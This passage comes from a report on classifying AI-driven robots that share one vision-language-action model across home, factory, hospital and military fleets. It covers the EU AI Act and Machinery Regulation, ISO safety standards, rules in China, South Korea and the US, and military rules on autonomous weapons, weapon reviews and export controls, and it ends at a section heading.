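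Neither part lists robot arms or humanoids. A robot comes under Part A if it contains a machine-learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure, such as detecting a person and stopping the machine. Packing boxes is not a protective measure, even if a packing error could do a lot of damage.

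A VLA can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act without triggering an outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation. The two laws define the term differently. Under the AI Act, a component qualifies if its failure would endanger someone. The Machinery Regulation requires that a safety component serve a protective function and be sold separately, and that the machine be able to work without it. A robot's main model doesn't meet the last condition, because the robot can do very little without it.

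This resolves much of the puzzle about Article 6(1a) and 6(1b), though the answer depends on machinery law as well as Article 6. Article 6(1b) prevails, and the VLA beside the person is a safety component. But if a separate, conventional system protects the person, machinery law lets the manufacturer assess the robot without an outside body, and the VLA is not high-risk. The argument over "automation" changes the outcome only for a robot that needs an outside assessment for some other reason.

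A second AI system could be one such reason. Suppose a factory arm has a VLA for its work and a separate self-evolving vision system that stops it when somebody comes close. The vision system puts the arm in Part A, but "in respect only of those systems". Under Article 6(1), the test is whether the *product* has to undergo an outside assessment. On a literal reading, the arm does, so the VLA becomes high-risk along with the vision system. If the Part A limit carries over to this test, only the vision system is high-risk. Neither law settles the point, but a maker could avoid the uncertainty by using a laser scanner with fixed rules to stop the arm.

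### What "self-evolving" means

Much now depends on a phrase that the Machinery Regulation does not define in technical terms. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, says the phrase has caused considerable debate among AI practitioners and lawyers and applies much more widely than many engineers assume.

On a narrow reading, a system is self-evolving only if it continues to learn after sale. The example model would not qualify, because its weights stay fixed between updates. This reading has some support in the Regulation, which refers to a machine's "learning phase" and requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise later as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. On a broad reading, any system whose behaviour came from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote is at least "partially" self-evolving. That would cover every VLA and almost every modern vision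 system. The broad reading makes more sense as policy, because a trained network is hard to check whether or not it is still learning, but the narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words.

Either way, the model must also ensure a safety function to come under Part A. A VLA would meet that condition if the developer relied on it to keep the arm away from people, but not if the developer left this job to a force limit and a light curtain. The rule therefore gives makers a reason to keep learned models out of protective roles, which many safety engineers would recommend anyway. But then no outside assessor has to examine the model that produces the dangerous movements.

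Self-evolving machines must meet extra design rules. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". They must record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The first rule would be awkward for a model like π0.7, whose main attraction is that it can take on tasks nobody defined. A manufacturer could comply by defining a long list of tasks and blocking prompts for anything else, but the robot would lose some of the flexibility that buyers want.

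Other requirements apply to every machine, including those that only the maker assesses. Machines must be able to identify the software they need to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to it. The makers of the example's factory arms could use the weight file's fingerprint for this. Errors in the control system's logic must also not lead to hazardous situations. That is demanding for a VLA, since even π0.7 often fails at unfamiliar tasks. A manufacturer can't promise an error-free model, so it has to show that the rest of the robot makes the errors harmless.

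### Managing workers and other Annex III uses

Annex III applies regardless of which product law covers the robot. It lists uses in eight areas, and the use most likely to matter in a factory is worker management. AI is high-risk if its provider intends it to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

A robot that works beside people already has cameras pointed at them, so adding such a function takes little effort. The European Commission's draft helps show which uses are high-risk. The factory arms in the example would be high-risk if they recorded how quickly each person handed over parts and sent a ranking to the supervisor, but not if they used the same images only to avoid hitting anyone. An arm that warned only the worker about a wrongly placed part would also not be high-risk, provided its makers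 had not designed it to push people to work faster.

A system that allocates tasks is likewise high-risk if it gives the hardest jobs to people it has rated as fast, but not if it assigns work by availability or by who holds a forklift permit. A firm cannot avoid this classification by putting the ranking into a separate program, because the Commission would assess modules that serve a listed purpose together as one system. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks is also unlikely to apply, because it excludes any system that profiles people, and rating someone's performance at work is a standard example of profiling.

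A few other Annex III entries could cover robots. The entry on AI used as a safety component in running electricity, gas or water supplies might include an inspection robot that can control a valve. The entry on emotion recognition might include a home or hospital robot that judges from a person's face whether they are upset. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The Act currently lists only biometric uses, such as emotion recognition, for outside assessment.

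The move to Section B has left a gap where the two routes overlap. If a Section A product also has an Annex III use, the amended Act requires the provider to follow the product law's assessment procedure. It has no matching rule for Section B. Article 2(2) provides that "only" a handful of articles apply to a high-risk system in a Section B product, and Article 6(2) is not among them. Taken literally, this means a factory robot with a self-evolving safety system could rank workers without meeting the Annex III duties, even though those duties would apply to a less hazardous robot doing the same thing. A court would probably avoid that result by reading Article 2(2) as limited to the duties that come from Article 6(1). The legislators were trying to remove an overlap in machine safety, and the recital that explains the move does not mention worker management.

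### What applies when

The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards were late. Annex III uses had been due to come under the rules in August 2026, and AI in regulated products in August 2027. The current dates are:

- 20 January 2027: the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, which still applies to new machines until then.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules begin for Annex III uses.
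- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules begin for AI in Annex I products. The delegated acts for machinery must apply by the same date.

A factory arm sold between January 2027 and August 2028 must meet the Machinery Regulation in full, including the rules on control systems and, where Part A applies, assessment by a notified body, but it does not have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products. A notified body examining a learned safety system in 2027 will therefore work from general machinery requirements, without detailed rules on training data or human oversight. This period lasts a little over 18 months, during which the example's factory arms would run for about 12 million hours, at 8 million hours a year.

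Until machinery has its own AI standards, the amending law lets manufacturers use official standards written for the AI Act to show that a high-risk system meets the corresponding machinery requirements. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that the machinery standards on AI did not yet exist.

The two laws treat existing designs differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, each arm that goes on the market from 20 January 2027 must comply, even if identical arms went on sale earlier. The AI Act's grace period covers a whole type and model. If a maker lawfully sells one high-risk hospital robot before August 2028, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new rules, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

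This grace period suits hardware better than models. If a developer replaces a robot's weights every month, the robot will have the same body at the end of the year but may behave quite differently. The amendments do not specify how large a change in the weights counts as a significant change in design.

### The example robots, classified

The table applies the procedure to the three civilian fleets. The assumption in every row is that a failure of the VLA could endanger someone, so differences in classification come from the product law and the outside assessment.

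| Robot | Product law or other route | Tier under the AI Act | Assessor | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home humanoid, if a household appliance with Wi-Fi | Radio Equipment Directive (Section A) | Not high-risk | Manufacturer | Applies now |
| Home humanoid, if machinery | Machinery Regulation (Section B) | Same as a factory arm | Same as a factory arm | 20 January 2027 |
| Factory arm with a conventional safety system | Machinery Regulation (Section B) | Not high-risk | Manufacturer or integrator | 20 January 2027 |
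| Factory arm with a self-evolving safety system | Machinery Regulation (Section B) | High-risk, with duties set by machinery law | Notified body | 20 January 2027 for the outside assessment, 2 August 2028 for AI requirements |
| Factory arm that also rates workers | Annex III of the AI Act | High-risk for that use | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital robot, if a class I medical device | Medical Device Regulation (Section A) | Not high-risk | Manufacturer | Applies now |
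| Hospital robot, if class IIa or above | Medical Device Regulation (Section A) | High-risk, with duties set by the AI Act | Notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The home result follows from the Radio Equipment Directive, which lets manufacturers assess the safety of their own products even if they don't use official standards. The directive sometimes requires an outside assessment for other reasons, such as interference with radio signals. The new Article 6(1c) clarifies that an assessment required only for such reasons does not count towards the high-risk test.

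The hospital rows depend on medical-device classes, which run from I (lowest risk) to III. The Medical Device Regulation generally puts powered patient hoists in class I, and software that drives a device takes the same class as the device. A robot that lifts patients could therefore be in class I, and its maker could assess it without a notified body. Surgical robots are in higher classes and do need one. Regulators would probably not be content to treat a humanoid that decides how to pick up a frail patient like a motorised hoist, but the classification rules do not clearly prevent it.

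Medical devices may also leave Section A. The July amendments kept them there, but in December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving them to Section B in a separate reform.

On these readings, few of the example's robots are in the high-risk tier. If the factory arms have conventional safety systems and do not rate anyone, at most the 200 hospital robots are high-risk, or 0.9% of the 22,300 machines. If the factory arms have self-evolving safety systems, the share rises to about 10%. The 20,000 home robots are probably not high-risk unless they count as machinery and also have self-evolving safety systems. A self-evolving system that stops a robot from hitting people would need an outside assessor in a factory, where the people are trained adults, but might not need one in a home with small children.

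Robots outside the tier still have to meet product-safety law, and those that talk to people may come under the AI Act's transparency rules. But only the maker has to check these robots before sale.

### Arguments for and against moving machinery

The main argument for the change is that it avoids double regulation. A machine with AI that affects safety came under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, each with its own requirements, documents and supervisors. EUROGIP gives the examples of an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people. With the move to Section B, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

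This argument is weaker than it appears. The AI Act already allowed manufacturers of Section A products to combine the two sets of tests and documents, and its requirements for high-risk AI were part of the assessment under product law. The European Commission's May draft still described these arrangements as a way to comply with both laws "within a single compliance framework". The official justification for the move, in recital 42, is only that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps". Manufacturers still had to interpret two sets of requirements, so the move probably saves them some work, but not a whole second assessment.

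The argument from sector expertise is better. Whether a bad command injures someone depends on the robot's speed, tool, guards and stops, and machinery assessors have long judged these together. A specialist in machine safety is more likely than a general AI supervisor to notice that a force limit is useless when the robot is holding a knife. But machinery assessors have much less experience with training data or with models that are updated by download, so the content of the delegated acts matters a great deal.

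The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, have criticised the omnibus as deregulation. EDRi called the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 a major rollback of digital protections. They are criticising the whole package, most of which does not concern robots, but the machinery provisions give some support to their criticism.

The biggest problem for workers is that employers' duties under Article 26 of the AI Act may disappear. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and to assign competent people to oversee it, but it is not among the articles that the machinery delegated acts must reflect. The Machinery Regulation is also poorly suited to such duties, since it mostly addresses the companies that make and sell machines, not those that use them.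 Member states can fill the gap, because both laws allow national rules that protect workers, and EU workplace-safety law already places duties on employers. But protection would then vary from country to country.

Digital-rights groups have a similar concern about harms other than physical injury. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, while the delegated acts will add "health and safety requirements" to a law about machines. A rule against robots that work less reliably around people with dark skin might not count as such a requirement unless somebody could get hurt. Authorities that protect fundamental rights also lose the AI Act's guaranteed access to the technical documents for these systems.

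The Commission could answer part of this criticism by writing strong delegated acts, since the law requires a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. Restoring the employer's duties this way would be harder, because the Commission's mandate covers requirements for the design and construction of machines. A union that wants those duties back for factory robots will probably have to seek them in employment law.

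## Classifying by use in safety standards and outside the EU

The Machinery Regulation requires a factory arm to be safe, but it leaves much of the engineering detail, such as how the arm must stop when somebody opens a gate, to technical standards. Many robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. They are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one with official EU status gets a legal presumption that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. The committees that write these standards also sort robots by setting, so a manufacturer that has worked out which law applies must classify the robot again to find the right standard.

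### The people a standard expects near the robot

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot alone, as an "incomplete machine" that still needs a tool and a task. Part 2 covers integration, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal (ISO, 2025).

Both parts of ISO 10218 are for workplaces. ISO (2025) excludes sites where "the public, all ages or non-working adults have access", and robots that handle, lift or transport people. The people near these robots are therefore working adults, whom an employer can train and separate from the robots with a fence. Of the example's four fleets, only the factory arms fall within the standard's scope.

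The new Part 2 includes the rules for collaborative work, where people and robots share a space. It covers the "robot application", which, according to A3, the American automation trade group, includes the workpieces and task programs as well as the machinery. An integrator therefore assesses an arm doing a particular job. A VLA has no task program in the usual sense, and the nearest equivalent is the prompt. The integrator would have to reassess the arm for each new kind of prompt, or decide in advance which prompts to allow.

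ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people outside industry. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots, and ISO lists the main types as mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. A draft revision from ISO (2024) extends the standard to service robots generally, including those in professional use, and drops the clauses on person carriers. Physical contact is a normal part of these robots' work. The draft has clauses on collisions, instability while carrying loads, and autonomous decisions. According to a footnote, makers should check whether standard figures, such as how fast people approach a machine, are right for elderly people and children.

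The home humanoid falls under ISO 13482. The hospital robot may fall under neither standard, because ISO 10218 excludes lifting people and ISO 13482 excludes medical devices. Its maker would then have to use medical-device standards.

A humanoid sold for both factories and homes has the opposite problem. The draft of ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several intended uses if any of them is within its scope, so the maker would have to meet the service-robot requirements as well as the industrial ones. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the maker's intentions, so it does not help when a customer gives a factory humanoid a household job the maker never planned for.

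### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Safety engineers often stop a machine by cutting its power. A fixed arm with brakes then stays where it is, but a two-legged robot can fall over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 70 cm, the fall releases about 450 joules, roughly as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from four and a half metres. Limiting the force of the robot's hands, the usual safeguard with collaborative arms, does not protect people from the fall.

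No existing standard fully covers self-balancing robots in factories. According to ISO's proposal for a new one, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, on legs or wheels. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a guide that found none of five relevant ISO texts had been published. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028.

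ISO 25785-1 will not cover home humanoids. ISO limits it to workplaces "where the public is excluded or restricted from access" and points to ISO 13482 for household robots. The revised ISO 13482 is already in final approval, so it will probably come out first.

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's criticism that the revision has no limits, test methods or enforcement suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. This seems partly unfair, since the 2024 draft has verification requirements for most hazards and an example test for braking distance, and enforcement is a matter for the law. The lack of limits is more worrying, because if the final text gives no figure for how hard a robot may press against a child, each manufacturer will have to choose its own.

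Two ISO drafts apply to more than one setting. ISO 25874 would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it excludes robots already covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482, so it would fill gaps more than unify the field. ISO 26264-1 concerns datasets for humanoid robots and is the only standard discussed here that clearly extends to the model. According to ISO, it applies to anyone who creates or manages data for training, selecting or evaluating a humanoid's models, whether the robot works in industry, services or medicine. By contrast, the safety requirements in the ISO 13482 draft apply to the robot's manufacturer and supplier, so a company that only trained the model's weights has no duties under it.

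Safety standards will probably still sort robots by setting after this redrafting. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* starts from "How & Where The Robot Is Used". Prather and Keller's review of nine uses shows that different uses need different standards. They consider most warehouse risks manageable with existing standards and some additions, but they place care of elderly and disabled people among the highest-stakes uses and think it needs new standards of its own.

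### China and South Korea

China has no general AI law, according to *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), a survey by the law firm Freshfields. It has concentrated on standards instead. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* reports that the industry ministry unveiled a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) on 28 February 2026. Freshfields notes that the framework adopted that month is not public, so a foreign manufacturer can't use it to classify a robot.

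Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a further draft from the ministry, released in August, which proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028. Some would sort robots by setting, with requirements for humanoids in "structured and semi-structured industrial environments". The draft also calls for a common method of grading what humanoids can do, so China may end up sorting them by both use and capability. The city of Hangzhou is developing its own tiers for embodied AI products.

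A standard system is a programme for writing standards and imposes no duties by itself. The planned standards mostly concern the finished robot. They include rules for giving humanoids unique identifiers, which would help an inspector trace a specific robot. But two robots with different identifiers can run the same weights, so tracing a shared fault would also require a record of the model version.

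South Korea's approach is closer to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since early 2026, places stricter duties on "high-impact" AI, including human oversight, continuing risk assessment and transparency. Freshfields expects robots in healthcare or critical infrastructure to fall into this tier. For systems outside this tier, the transparency and assessment measures are voluntary.

Like the EU's high-risk tier, the high-impact tier depends on how an AI system is used. The Act also has a separate safety duty for AI trained with very large amounts of computation. That duty is closer to a duty on the model, but the example model is much too small to fall under it.

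### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and it divides robots between agencies according to whom they might hurt. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers by regulating the employers that use factory arms. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) protects consumers by regulating the firms that make, import or sell home humanoids.

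OSHA has no specific standard for robots. It relies largely on each employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards, and voluntary standards help to show which hazards an employer should have recognised. Fixed arms are covered by the American version of ISO 10218, and mobile industrial robots by R15.08. The American National Standards Institute describes a third part of R15.08, dated 2026, on what the user of the robots must do on its own site. This is a useful addition because most robot standards concentrate on the maker or integrator.

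The CPSC can seek a recall after a humanoid goes on sale, but it does not generally approve products beforehand. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, notes that the CPSC has no mandatory standard for consumer robots with AI, and that its frameworks suit products that change little after leaving the factory. A home humanoid can get new weights overnight. Ingold also finds it unclear which agency should receive and act on reports of robot incidents. An employer must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, but that report would not necessarily alert anyone responsible for home robots with the same weights.

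State AI laws do little to fill this gap because most target decisions about people. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement applies from January 2027 and requires transparency about automated decisions. California has new rules on automated decisions about consumers. A robot that folds laundry or packs boxes doesn't make such decisions, though a factory arm that ranks workers might.

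Privacy law may matter more in homes. Illinois requires informed written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers such as face scans, and damages run from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A visitor whose face the robot scans will not have given written consent. If the robot sends its images to a hosted model that identifies faces, the model's developer could be the company that needs consent.

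A few state laws do attach duties to models. California's SB 53 applies to developers of large frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act will add further duties from January 2027. Neither law is likely to cover the example model's developer. If a factory instead ran its robot arms on one of OpenAI's largest models, OpenAI would have duties under SB 53, but these concern catastrophic risks and would do little to help a worker whose hand was crushed.

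### The example robots in three systems

The table assumes that the factory arms have conventional safety systems and do not rate workers, and that the home humanoid counts as a household appliance with Wi-Fi.

| | EU | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Not high-risk. The manufacturer or integrator assesses it before sale. | No federal AI tier. The employer must control recognised hazards. | Probably not high-impact |
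| Home humanoid | Not high-risk. The manufacturer assesses it before sale. | No federal AI tier. The CPSC can seek a recall. | Probably not high-impact |
| Duty on the model | Possible, under the rules for general-purpose models | Only for developers of very large models, in some states | Only for AI trained with very large amounts of computation |

Neither fleet is in a strict AI tier anywhere. In the EU, this is because product law does not require an outside assessment of the robots. South Korea does not count packing boxes or doing housework as high-impact uses, though ordinary product and workplace safety law still applies. The United States has no such tier at the federal level.

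The practical difference is larger than the table suggests. An EU manufacturer must prepare technical documentation before selling either robot, but US federal safety law generally requires no equivalent. A developer that sold the same weights in both markets might therefore get detailed questions about failure rates only from its European customers.

### Whether the rules trail deployment

Ingold argues that robots are reaching American homes before the rules are ready. The company Figure tested its third-generation humanoid in homes in late 2025, and the Chinese company Unitree has been shipping a $4,900 humanoid. Liu (2026) makes a broader case in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, defining governance lag as the delay and mismatch between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response that can deal with its effects.

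The timetables support this for standards. China's industry ministry wants humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, and the capacity to deploy them on a scale of 10,000 units, but its key standards are due by 2028. In the United States, Agility Robotics unveiled its Digit 5 humanoid in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to stay behind physical barriers and that the new one is meant to work near people without barriers. On Novanta's timeline, the safety standard for such robots is almost two years away.

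Other evidence for the lag is less direct. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind technical advances, but it covered research papers, not robots on sale. Much of Liu's argument concerns jobs, wages and market power, which safety standards were never meant to address. Liu also concedes that there is little data on the deployment of general-purpose robots, which makes it hard to measure how far behind the rules are.

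The usual reply is that general law already applies, which is enough to reject the literal claim that home robots have no rulebook. A manufacturer that sells a dangerous humanoid can face a recall or a lawsuit even if no standard for humanoids exists. Freshfields similarly says that regulation in the UK, which has no AI statute, is harder to map but not necessarily lighter. Liu accepts that governance lag "does not imply a regulatory vacuum".

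There is also a case for waiting to write detailed standards. One written a few years ago might have required barriers around every humanoid, which would have prevented the Digit 5 from being sold for its intended work. Novanta describes avoiding overly prescriptive requirements as one of the working group's main challenges.

But general law is a poor substitute for a standard in two respects. Negligence depends on what a reasonable manufacturer would have done, and courts often look to published standards as evidence. Without a standard for walking robots, each side has to bring experts to argue over how a humanoid should stop. An injured American worker also usually can't sue the employer for negligence, because workers' compensation replaces that claim. The worker would have to sue the manufacturer, and perhaps the model's developer, over a failure that may be hard to trace.

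The other weakness is that lawsuits come after injuries, and a good early record reveals little about rare injuries. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, mostly behind barriers. If a humanoid seriously injured someone once in every million hours, there would be about a 94% chance of no such injury in 65,000 hours. At the same rate, the example's home robots, which run for 20 million hours a year, would seriously injure about 20 people a year. The prospect of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to prevent these injuries, but they can't tell from the record so far whether they have succeeded.

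The lag is therefore mainly a lack of agreed methods for showing that a robot is safe. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, about when the Machinery Regulation takes effect, and will have no published standard to follow for walking robots. Its Digit 5 uses AI to detect people nearby and then stops or sits down. If that AI counts as self-evolving, a notified body will have to work out for itself how to test a robot that can fall on someone when it stops.

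## Placing military uses

The example's 100 army supply vehicles run the same weights as its home humanoids and factory arms. But the AI Act does not apply to an army's use of the vehicles, and civil machinery law may not either. Armies have their own rules for weapons, but those may not cover an unarmed vehicle that carries food and fuel.

### What the AI Act excludes

Article 2(3) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than on who is acting, so it covers a private contractor that runs supply vehicles for an army as well as the army itself.

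*Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the legislators' reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law already governs military activity. The legislators considered international law the better framework for AI used with lethal force and for other military AI, which would include a system that only drives a supply truck.

The word "exclusively" matters most to a company with both military and civilian customers. Suppose a firm sells one driving system to armies and to mines. Under the recital, the firm must comply with the Act because one of the system's purposes is civil, but the army's own use of the system stays outside the Act. Hiru News reports that Foundation, an American start-up, is developing its Phantom humanoid for both military and civilian work.

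The limits of the exclusion are less clear, because the Act does not define the three excluded purposes. ECNL (2022), a paper from a civil-society organisation, noted during drafting that the EU treaties seem to treat "military" and "defence" as different things. Verfassungsblog considers the line between national security and public security a bigger problem. The Act covers policing and border control and classes several uses in those areas as high-risk, but a government that wanted humanoids to patrol a border could call the job national security. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a government cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by invoking national security, so a court might read the exclusion more narrowly than its wording suggests.

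### When a robot moves between civil and military use

Suppose an army buys some of the factory robot arms from the example for a repair depot. The manufacturer had to meet civil product law before the sale, and the army's purchase doesn't remove that obligation. Once the army uses the arms only for military purposes, the AI Act stops applying to that use, even if the army fine-tunes the model. EU workplace-safety law may still protect the depot's mechanics, since it exempts armed forces only where the nature of their work inevitably conflicts with it.

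A robot can also move from military to civil use. Under the recital, anyone who uses a military system for a civil purpose, even temporarily, must make sure it complies with the Act. An army that lent its supply vehicles to a flood-relief operation would have this duty.

The duty may have little content, however, because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation exclude military products on different grounds. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". That second exclusion depends on how the maker designed the machine, while the AI Act's depends on how somebody uses it. If the army sells its vehicles to a quarry, the AI Act applies again, but the Machinery Regulation arguably still does not, because their maker designed them for an army. Since July 2026, the AI Act has left nearly all the high-risk duties for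 machinery to the Machinery Regulation. Neither law would then set requirements for the model that drives among the quarry's workers.

A regulator could reply that converting an army vehicle for quarry work makes it a new machine. That argument would be good if the quarry had changed the brakes or steering, but weaker if it had changed only the model's prompts.

### Whether the exclusion covers the model

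Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not general-purpose AI models. This looks deliberate, because the Act's exclusion for scientific research, a few paragraphs later, covers "AI systems or AI models". On the plain wording, a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must meet the Act's duties for such models, whether its customers are hospitals or armies.

This reading is also the sensible one for the example model. Its developer sells mainly to civil customers, who would lose the benefit of any model duties if 100 vehicles out of 22,300 were enough to remove those duties. A model built only for armies is a harder case. The wording would still put it within the Act, but Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, and a defence ministry could argue that inspecting its supplier's model interferes with those powers. A court would probably be sympathetic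 to that argument. The safest conclusion is that a shared model stays within the Act even if it has a military customer, and that the status of a purely military model is unsettled.

### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

In the United States, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed vehicles that people operate remotely. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the example's supply vehicles if the US Army used them.

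The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". War on the Rocks points out that this standard doesn't require a human to approve each attack, although officials often say it does. Senior leaders must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems supervised by an operator don't need these extra reviews.

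A model that takes prompts is hard to place in this scheme because the same weights can fall into either category, depending on the prompt. Suppose the army mounts a gun on the supply vehicle and lets the model aim and fire it. The vehicle is working as a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator marks one truck on a screen and tells it to hit that truck, but as an autonomous weapon if the operator tells it to hit any truck that comes down the road. The definitions don't settle which category the vehicle belongs in, because one depends on what a weapon *can* do and the other on what it is *intended* to do. A cautious reviewer would treat the vehicle as autonomous unless other software blocked the open-ended prompt.

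The directive deals with later changes better than the EU's civil rules do. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Software changes also call for regression tests, which check that earlier safety features still work. An overnight update to the model weights in an armed vehicle could require both, whereas the AI Act leaves open when an update counts as significant.

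The directive is fairly demanding on paper, but there is not much evidence of how well its senior review works. Breaking Defense reports that, as of 2019, no weapon had ever had to go through the review. This could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or that programmes had designed their weapons to stay semi-autonomous. Breaking Defense also reports that the 2023 revision added no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for letting officials waive the review and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

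The directive is also due to change. President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No replacement appears to have come out by early December. Meanwhile, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has been setting up a new command for autonomous warfare. A Senate panel has also approved rules on autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but its approval doesn't make them law.

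One question for the rewrite is whether software can be a weapon system by itself. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that the software which combines sensor data and picks targets should itself count as a weapon system. If the unarmed supply vehicle's cameras sent target locations to artillery, the current directive would not cover the vehicle because it carries no weapon, but under the CSIS proposal its targeting software could need a review.

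Allied forces describe the human role in different words. The Cove, an Australian Army site, quotes British doctrine as requiring "meaningful human control" and NATO's principles as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but neither phrase gives engineers a test they can apply to a prompt.

### Legal review of new weapons

International law adds a review that applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Every EU member state is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

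Lawyers reviewing the armed vehicle would ask, among other things, whether its users could aim it at soldiers and military equipment without striking civilians indiscriminately. The lawyers can rely on accuracy measurements for a conventional gun, but a VLA's accuracy depends on what the model recognises, which may change with the prompt, the weather or people's clothing. If the model distinguished rifles from shovels only as reliably as π0.7 handles unfamiliar tasks, the weapon would be very hard to approve for use anywhere civilians might be present.

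The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to repeat the review when a modification alters how a weapon functions. Under that advice, fitting the gun would require a review, and a major update to the model's weights probably would too. The supply vehicle without a gun would normally get no review, since carrying food is not a means of attack. Few states are known to have a standing review procedure, and Article 36 doesn't require states to publish the results.

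### Export controls on robots and weights

Export controls may apply to a robotic vehicle before anyone arms it. The EU's common military list, which member states use to control arms exports, includes ground vehicles and robots specially designed for military use, with or without weapons. It also includes software specially designed or modified for such equipment. A separate EU regulation controls "dual-use" items, which are civil goods with military applications.

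Whether these export rules cover model weights depends on how the developer made them. A copy fine-tuned to drive army vehicles in convoys under fire was probably modified for military use, and exporting it would need a licence. The original weights, which household robots also use to fold laundry, were not modified for the military and probably don't fit any entry on the dual-use list. Authorities can still require a licence for an unlisted item if it is intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

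It is also unclear whether weights are software at all. The control lists define software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions, while a weight file is a collection of numbers. Weights may fit better under "technology", which covers the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The US Commerce Department took roughly that approach in January 2025, when it created a technology control for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example model would have been thousands of times too small to be covered. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

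These controls mostly fail once a developer publishes a general robot model, because the dual-use lists exempt software and technology in the public domain. A foreign army can then download the model without anyone applying for a licence. If the model is hosted instead, a foreign customer can send in camera images and receive movement commands without ever receiving the weights, so a rule about exporting weights may not apply. US arms-export law partly covers such cases because it also controls "defense services", which can include helping a foreign army to use military equipment.

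### Foundation, Scout AI and the Army's humanoid competition

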